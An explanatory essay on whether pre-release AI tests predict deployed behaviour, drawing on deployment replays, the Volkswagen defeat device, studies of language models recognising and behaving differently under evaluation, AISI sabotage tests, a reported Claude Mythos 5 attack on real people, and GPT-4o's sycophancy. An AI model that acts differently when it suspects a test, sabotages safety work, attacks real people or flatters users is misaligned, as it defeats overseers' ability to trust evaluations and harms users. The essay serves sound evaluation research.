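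In a test of realism, GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions also produced rates of misbehaviour close to those in real use. These results are good evidence that the simulation works for an existing model. The forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories goes beyond this evidence, and the paper does not compare it with GPT-5.5's behaviour in use.

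### Rare harms, changing users and new features

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the limit was about 1 in 35,000, assuming the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to cause trouble, then adjusting the measured rates to account for the oversampling. Red-teaming is still necessary for the rarest harms.

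The replay also leaves out users' reactions to the new model, because users wrote their messages to the old one. If the new model is better at medicine, people may bring it harder medical questions. The replay also ends after a single reply, so it leaves out what users ask next. In preliminary experiments, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The factor of 2.5 suggests that user behaviour changed only modestly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but those models were fairly similar, and the researchers warn against assuming the same for a large jump in capability.

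The way people use a model also changes while it is in service. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's updates to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from long periods and now think the most recent ones may be a better guide.

New features are a harder problem because past conversations cannot contain requests for a tool that did not exist. Before releasing a feature to everyone, a developer would have to write plausible requests, as in a conventional test, or offer the feature to a small group of users and study how they use it.

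### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI has access to its users' conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published. For three recent models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

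Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five models and about 100,000 conversations. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but much too rough to support a claim such as "no more than 1 in 10,000". Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat's conversations are mostly short, and 3% of those sampled contain only a greeting.

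Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories by a fairly small amount, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty much worse.

Public data lets outsiders test different companies' models on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 WildChat prompts and 15 models from four developers, using GPT-5.4 to identify misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. This might mean that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations is some guide to its behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest another explanation, that both methods mostly measure general quality. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4, as an OpenAI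 model, may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but a judge from a different company would have been a better check.

The hospital is better placed than most outsiders to test an update, because it has its own nurses' questions. Before accepting the update, it could run last month's 15,000 questions through the new version. If the questions were independent and pharmacists found no excessive doses in the replies, the hospital could claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 5,000 for questions like last month's.

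## When a system behaves differently because it is being tested

Replaying last month's questions is a good guide to how the assistant will behave next month only if it treats a replayed question like a live one. A system that responds to signs of a test can pass a test of the right version, with the right questions in the right proportions, and still fail on the wards.

In the formula for the failure rate in service, *p* = Σ *q*ᵢ*f*ᵢ, distribution shift changes the shares *q*ᵢ or adds new kinds of question. If the system recognises that it is being tested, the failure probability *f*ᵢ for the same question differs between the test and service. Adding more questions doesn't help if they all carry the same signs of being a test.

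### Volkswagen's diesel software

The best-known example is Volkswagen's emissions software. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software on certain diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, at up to 40 times the legal standard.

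The test was easy to recognise because the car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds, so that results for different cars are comparable. The driven wheels turn, but nobody moves the steering wheel. The regulators' notice of violation listed the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure among the signs that the software used. Moritz Contag and colleagues (2017) later extracted code from engine computers and found that it compared distance travelled with time, and treated the drive as a test as long as the two stayed within a narrow band around an official schedule.

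In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx standard, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the standard on rollers in a California Air Resources Board (CARB) laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the standard on the road too, except on hilly rural routes.

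This did not yet prove that the software recognised the test, because hills and traffic can also raise emissions on the road, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions. Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but CARB still found excessive emissions afterwards. CARB then put a car back on the rollers, where hills and traffic could not affect the result, and repeated one phase of the official test many times. The car had handled those speeds cleanly before, but the full sequence matched no official schedule, and NOx rose as the run went on.

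Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed a "defeat device", the legal term for such software. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* lists the four-cylinder cars as model years 2009 to 2015, so the official test had missed the problem for seven model years.

### Road tests and checks on cars in use

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded by making its tests less predictable. Within days, it told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

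Europe added a test on public roads, which the European Commission had begun preparing before the scandal. From September 2017, new types of car had to complete a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through town, country and motorway with portable instruments on board. The rules at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, partly because portable instruments are less accurate, and reduced this to 1.43 times from 2020. Later rules also require authorities to check cars already in customers' hands, and let accredited independent laboratories do the same. Manufacturers can't prepare these cars for the test, as they can the ones they submit for approval.

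The rules for road tests specify ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer could design a car to be clean only within them. Something similar had already happened with the laboratory test, when Volkswagen's update to remove the original switch left some European cars with full exhaust treatment only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that software that limited treatment in this way was also a defeat device, which the law permits only in narrow circumstances.

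That software did not need to recognise a test, because the laboratory was always warm enough. An engineer could have found the problem by testing at 5 °C, as with any other gap in coverage. Someone could find the original switch only by changing the signs that a test was under way while keeping the driving much the same.

### How awareness arises in language models

A language model can come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's emissions software, which engineers deliberately wrote to detect tests. The model's training text includes published tests and articles about testing AI, so it can learn what tests look like. Later training rewards outputs that a grader marks highly, which can favour reasoning about how the output will be graded.

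In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model on difficult tasks, before any safety training. They measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). When the model was given alignment tests, the share of cases with such a mention rose from 2% to 20.6% over this part of training, which had itself included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not begun to mention alignment tests regardless of the kind of test.

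"Metagaming" is a broader term for reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee a task. This reasoning can be wrong. For example, a model can correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the grader will reward it for following a dangerous instruction.

### Three ways to measure awareness

Researchers can ask a model directly whether a conversation comes from a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five differently worded questions about each transcript, and each model's score for a transcript was the share of its answers that called it an evaluation. The models' AUC, the measure also used in the sepsis studies, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from each of the three commercial developers, the newest did best.

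This measures whether a model can spot a test when asked, but the model may never consider the question unprompted. The choice of model that writes the transcripts can also easily distort the comparison. Every model rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those by other models, whoever the user was. Which model wrote the real-use transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

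Another method is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and count how often it mentions being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, did this before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that considers this possibility has not necessarily concluded that it is being tested, or changed its behaviour as a result.

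But Li and colleagues call written suspicion a lower bound on recognition, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that, in a test where a model might falsify a log, metagaming in the reasoning fell from 54.9% late in o3's task training to 2.7% in the released version, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not interpret this result. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or to leave its thoughts about the grader unwritten. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

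The remaining method uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) recorded these activations for 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The researchers averaged the differences within each pair to get a direction in the space of activations. A new prompt is scored by how far its activations lie along that direction.

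In all six open-weight models studied, the score at the best layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The internal score for a prompt barely predicted what the model wrote in response. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted the output at least as well. So either the internal score and the written outputs measure different things, or at least one of them is a poor measure.

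Anthropic has used internal readings on its own models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that the card gives almost no indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because a reader of the audit needs to know the effect on behaviour.

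According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that current ways of measuring this are imperfect. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model voiced suspicion of being tested too often for the tests to be reliable.

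### What a recognised test is worth

Suppose a safe model always passes a certain safety test, and an unsafe one that doesn't recognise the test passes 10% of the time. Let *a* be the probability that an unsafe model recognises the test and behaves well because of it. The unsafe model then passes with probability *a* + 0.1(1 − *a*), so the likelihood ratio of a pass, in favour of safety, is

LR = 1 / (*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*))

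An assessor who starts with even odds would draw these conclusions from one pass:

| *a* | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 0.96 | 1.04 | 51% |

More tests may not make up for this. If the model recognises each test independently, then at *a* = 0.96 it would take 63 passes to reach the ratio of 10 that a single unrecognised test provides. If an unsafe model instead recognises either all of the tests or none, it passes all of them with a probability of at least *a*, so the ratio can never exceed 1/*a*. With *a* at 0.5, a thousand passes would give a ratio of at most 2.

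A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so it would be a mistake to use AISI's 96% as *a* in the formula. If an unsafe model recognised 96% of tests but behaved better in a tenth of those, *a* would be 0.096 and a pass would still have a ratio of about 5.4. If it behaved better in half of them, the ratio would be 1.9.

The 96% also describes the model that AISI tested, whereas *a* describes what that model would do if it were unsafe, which nobody can measure directly on a model that may well be safe. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that if models often know when they are being audited and can strategically conceal misalignment, we should not expect an audit to catch them. In that case *a* would be high, but how far the argument applies to current models is an open question.

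### Whether awareness changes behaviour

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying that it is being tested, and behaving differently as a result. Evidence about whether the model behaves differently is the most useful and the hardest to get, because it requires comparing the same model's behaviour in tests and in real use.

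Hsu and Arnesen's OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), compared agents' behaviour in a test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The test checked whether agents respect warnings they meet in the middle of a long task, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

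The explanation seems to be the aim that the models inferred for the test. When their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, the success rate was 61.3%. When it guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the task, the rate was 22.8%, perhaps because suspecting a trick gives a model a reason to disregard the warning. A confusing test case might cause both a wrong guess and a failure, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what the models were told about the test. Telling them only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right aim raised the success rate substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially.

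The test cases only approximately matched the real cases, so some of the gap may come from ordinary differences between them. Even so, the study gives reason not to assume that awareness always makes a model look safer. It also casts doubt on the assumption in the calculation above that a safe model always passes. If a safe model passes only 60% of the time because it misreads the test, a pass has a ratio of 6 at *a* = 0 and only 1.1 at *a* = 0.5. At *a* = 0.96 the ratio is 0.62, so a pass would count slightly against safety.

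OpenAI notes in *How we measure alignment*, published in late 2026, that models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore help to rank models even when the rate it gives is wrong, but a ranking is not enough to support a safety case that claims a maximum failure rate.

The hospital could have pharmacists compare the assistant's live replies with its test replies to matching questions. More errors in the live replies would show that something differs between the two settings, as it did between the road and the laboratory for the Jetta. To find out whether the assistant is responding to the test, the hospital could follow CARB and change only the signs of a test. It could send each question twice, once in a nurse's abbreviations and once under a heading like "Medication safety assessment, item 14". Different error rates would show that the signs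 matter, but equal rates would rule out only an effect from that particular heading.

### Experiments that suppress awareness

Developers with access to a model's internals can try to remove its recognition that it is being tested. They find a direction that represents "this is a test", as Heidari and colleagues did, and subtract it from the activations while the model writes its reply. If the model then misbehaves more, the recognition was probably hiding some misbehaviour.

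*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The researchers steered against internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, many of them associated with fake or suspicious content. When they steered against some of these features, the model voiced less awareness of being tested and misbehaved more. Schoen and Nitishinskaya refer to earlier experiments in which awareness of alignment tests influenced how often o3 misbehaved. So *a* is probably above zero for at least some models and tests.

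Such an experiment can give a rough estimate of how many failures a model avoids because it recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary test cases and in 8% with awareness suppressed. If suppression did nothing else, the model was avoiding seven out of every eight failures because it recognised the test. But steering is crude and can damage a model in other ways. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering made one model return empty replies. The researchers therefore need to repeat the experiment, steering the model with unrelated directions at the same strength. If that raised misbehaviour to 3%, some of the increase to 8% would probably come from the damage, and the estimate of seven-eighths would be too high.

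It is also hard to know whether suppression has worked, because a model that no longer mentions tests may still recognise them. Heidari and colleagues could make models voice more awareness by steering towards the test side, but steering the other way did not consistently reduce it, largely because the models voiced so little to begin with. An experiment that finds no change in behaviour is therefore much weaker evidence than one that finds an increase. The hospital rents its model, so it cannot run either experiment.

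### More realistic tests

If a model recognises tests by their artificial details, testers can remove those details. UK AISI reports that it built a tool that simulates realistic conditions of use for its alignment tests. Anthropic seeds its scenarios with real internal transcripts and gives them realistic infrastructure, according to Kumari.

UK AISI's experience also shows how hard it is to interpret a good result. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. They also measured whether the models could tell the simulation from real use, and whether they did so unprompted. In a later round, AISI gave models a sabotage attempt that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus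 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. Opus 4.7 may be safer than the others or better at recognising the simulation. AISI advises caution about these results, partly because models are becoming more aware that they are being tested.

Test settings can also become less convincing as models improve. OpenAI observes that better models detect inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular choice. Testers therefore have to check realism again for every new model.

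Tests built from real use are harder for a model to recognise as tests, because the user's words are genuine. In Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's replay of past conversations, the model suspected a test about as rarely as in real traffic. The advantage is smaller for agents, because testers must simulate their tools. OpenAI acknowledges that one inconsistent response from a simulated tool can reveal the test and change the model's behaviour.

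Tests can also be built from real incidents. OpenAI turned failures it had observed during internal use of a long-running model into tests, and found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in service. Most realistic tests lack such direct evidence that their results carry over to live use. But this evidence covers only failures that OpenAI had already noticed, and the company rebuilt its monitoring in the same period, so the tests may not account for all of the improvement.

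Kumari reports that, besides relying on realistic tests, Anthropic plans to keep separate lines of argument that don't depend on them, such as monitoring models in use. This resembles Europe's decision to check cars on the road after approving them. However, an instrument in a car's exhaust measures NOx directly, while a monitor has to judge which actions are harmful and can miss harmful ones.

### Models that suspect tests in real use

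Testers may not need to stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested. Igor Ivanov designs alignment tests that he says models cannot distinguish from real data. He argues that it is acceptable for a model to expect tests everywhere as long as it cannot tell which situations are tests, because its behaviour in tests is then informative about its behaviour elsewhere.

A simple case shows why the difference matters more than the level. Suppose an unsafe model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and otherwise misbehaves at some fixed rate. If it suspects a share *t* of tests and a share *u* of live requests, its rate of misbehaviour in service is

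(1 − *u*) / (1 − *t*)

times the rate in the test. If it suspects 96% of both, the ratio is 1 and the test gives the right answer, although it needs many cases because so few of them reveal anything. If it suspects 96% of tests and only 10% of live requests, the live rate is 22.5 times the tested one.

Even if a model is equally suspicious of being tested in tests and in real use, its test results may not hold if it can also distinguish the two in some way that it doesn't mention. Suspicion in real use can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated.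 It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. This seems right, since the same mistaken belief can arise in service, and the stated belief may not be the real reason for the action. Passes and failures therefore deserve different treatment. A model that recognises a test has a reason to pass that may be absent in service, but recognising the test does not excuse a failure. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement.

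Stated suspicion of being tested is currently much less common in real use than in most tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. Rates were much higher in Hsu and Arnesen's selected Codex cases, at 4.6% to 23.5%, possibly because those cases all contained a warning or something like it. They are also the cases where it matters most that a safety test predicts the model's behaviour.

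## What reaches the user

Testers usually question a model through its API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text straight to the model. A nurse may instead use an app that adds a system prompt, keeps track of earlier messages, filters the reply and fits it onto a screen. The nurse can therefore get a worse answer than the tester did, even if both use the same weights on correctly configured servers and the model behaves the same way in tests and live use.

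In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat website, with memory and, where possible, web search switched off. Average accuracy across nine benchmarks was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, but some gaps were much larger. In one benchmark, the model reads a user's account of a personal dispute and, separately, a version with the rights and wrongs reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the user in both versions 27% of the time through the API and 56% of the time on the website.

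Wang and colleagues then added approximate copies of the websites' system prompts to their API requests. The answers became about as inconsistent between runs as those on the websites, but the accuracy gap barely changed. The researchers could not confirm that the API and the website ran the same version of each model, so a difference in the weights may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, the API score was a poor measure of how the website behaves.

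A model can behave better or worse through the API than in the chat product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in the chat product, while ChatGPT-5 was somewhat worse in the chat product. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) also reports gaps in both directions in how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. A tester therefore can't correct an API result by subtracting a fixed margin.

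### The parts of the product layer

A change to the system prompt can alter a model's behaviour within minutes, without any training. On 7 July 2025, an update to the code around xAI's Grok restored deprecated instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. During the 16 hours the update was live, Grok posted antisemitic and violent messages on X. xAI said the underlying model was not the cause, according to the news service JNS.

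Default settings matter because many people never change them. One such setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It also unintentionally lowered a third, Extended, which it restored on 4 February, so for 25 days people who had deliberately chosen more reasoning got less than before.

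Memory and context handling determine which parts of the conversation the model receives. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the product has to resend the earlier messages each time, and it may leave some out to save money. If the hospital's app sends only the last 20 messages, a nurse who gave the child's weight at the start of a long conversation will eventually get answers based on a guess at that weight. A test made of single questions would never reveal this problem.

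Tools add text to a model's input that neither the developer nor the user wrote. After Grok 4's release in July 2025, xAI found that when asked its surname, the model searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it searched for what Elon Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation and its remedy, which was to change the prompts. Before the meme spread, the same model with the same prompt could have given a harmless answer to the surname question.

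Filters can remove good answers as well as bad ones. If the assistant warns a nurse not to give 1,200 mg, the dose check may detect a figure above the limit and block the warning. Some products also switch models during a conversation. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's router moves particularly sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and that researchers cannot test this at scale through the API.

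A change to the display can matter even when it leaves the reply unchanged. In early 2026, Anthropic stopped showing Claude's reasoning by default in Claude Code. Some users had been reading it so they could stop the model when it misunderstood a task. Hiding the reasoning removed one of their safeguards, although the model itself worked as before.

Agents have a larger product layer, often called a harness or scaffold, which supplies the tools and carries out the model's instructions. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that some harnesses made the same model comply with more harmful requests, while others made little difference or reduced compliance. In the coding tests of *V³AST-Bench* (2026), the choice of harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. Researchers can't easily tell which part of a harness causes these effects.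 *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares six models with and without three scaffolds, and attributes any effect to the whole scaffold because each one also adds its own prompts.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product layer:

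| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that erased earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, it restored the higher default and called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff". The tests had correctly predicted a loss of quality, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind.

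The bug came from an attempt to save processing. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic caches recent conversations to make the next request cheaper and faster, but removes them from the cache after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after more than an hour, the servers would have to process the whole conversation again. The engineers decided to shorten the conversation by deleting the old reasoning once, when the user returned.

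On every turn for the rest of the session, the program deleted all but the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the program deleted the reasoning behind the current step too. Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also made requests keep missing the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

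The third change was a prompt instruction meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing found no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With enough evaluations, at least one score is likely to drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when both models drop by a similar amount.

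Customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected. A researcher who benchmarked Opus 4.6 that way in early April could have correctly reported that the model was as good as ever, while Claude Code users were getting worse results from it. Fortune (2026) reports that some of those users cancelled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

### Why reviews, tests and staff use missed the problems

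The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of a program), end-to-end tests, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and automated tests rarely include a wait that long.

Many staff were also using a different build from the public one, so their experience was weak evidence of what customers were experiencing. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One changed how an internal server queued messages, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning. The display change happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public build. Finding the cause took more than a week.

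How often idle sessions occur depends on the user, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 open when he read the company's report, and he estimates that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones (Willison, 2026). An average over all sessions could make the bug look minor even if it affected most of his work.

The three changes also affected different users at different times, so the complaints suggested a general, inconsistent decline, much as they had during Anthropic's serving faults in 2025. At first the company struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor staff use reproduced the problems.

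Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the exact public build of Claude Code, run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and roll out gradually any change that might reduce intelligence. It also had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The company is therefore giving its automated reviewer access to more repositories, which should help it catch bugs in how two programs interact when each looks correct on its own.

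### The analysis of 6,852 session files

Before Anthropic published its report, a user had measured a decline. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 6,852 Claude Code session files from four projects between 30 January and 1 April. Claude wrote the analysis from the logs of a programmer named Ben Vanik. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits an analysis with the same figures to Stella Laurenzo. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies her as the person behind a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page.

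The logs record specific changes in Claude's behaviour, beyond an impression that it had become lazy. Claude read 6.6 files per edit up to 12 February and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. Vanik interrupted it 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the first period and 5.9 times in the second.

Anthropic's report confirms that Claude Code got worse in March and that reduced reasoning was part of the cause. It does not confirm the analysis's main explanation, which links the decline to Anthropic hiding Claude's reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display. He added that it also kept the reasoning out of the local logs, so a model analysing them might wrongly conclude that Claude had not reasoned. Anthropic introduced the change between about 5 and 12 March,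 just after it lowered the default effort, so a decline caused by either would have appeared in the logs at about the same time.

The report also does not explain the start of the decline. In the logs, reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of Anthropic's three changes. Cherny pointed to 9 February, when Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason, a feature that came with Opus 4.6. The analysis measures its baseline amount of reasoning over the ten days before that date, so it may be comparing two models as well as two settings. Anthropic's report does not mention this feature.

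InfoQ writes that the symptoms in the analysis align closely with Anthropic's three causes. But the logs end two weeks before Anthropic added the length limit, so the symptoms can't be evidence about it, and the logs cover only the first week of the caching bug.

Some of the analysis's figures are also weaker than they look. A script that caught Claude making excuses or stopping too early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but Vanik wrote the script in response to that behaviour. The analysis reports that requests to the model rose eightyfold from February to March, but its February data contain 5,608 prompts from the user and only 1,498 requests, so many February requests are probably missing. The counts of reads and edits are more convincing, though they come from one user's unusually demanding work.

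### The flattering GPT-4o update

The faults in Claude Code arose between the model and the user. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, by contrast, changed the model's weights. The company had tested the new weights, but its tests measured the wrong things.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Users soon reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) wrote that it supported even delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively.

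The update combined several changes to training that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for the kind of replies that users gave a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the reward signal that had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to relying too much on short-term feedback.

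Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable results and decided to release the update, a decision it now calls wrong.

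The user trial could not have shown whether the model was flattering or helpful, because people may like both kinds equally. If each kind has an 80% chance of doing well in the trial, a good result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help to tell them apart. If expert testers would be uneasy about 60% of flattering models and 20% of helpful ones, their unease has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of flattery. These figures are invented, but they show how a few vague impressions can be better evidence than a precise measurement of approval.

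By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with its new model. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. Until the previous model was fully restored, someone who tested the new model without the revised prompt would have seen more flattery than users did.

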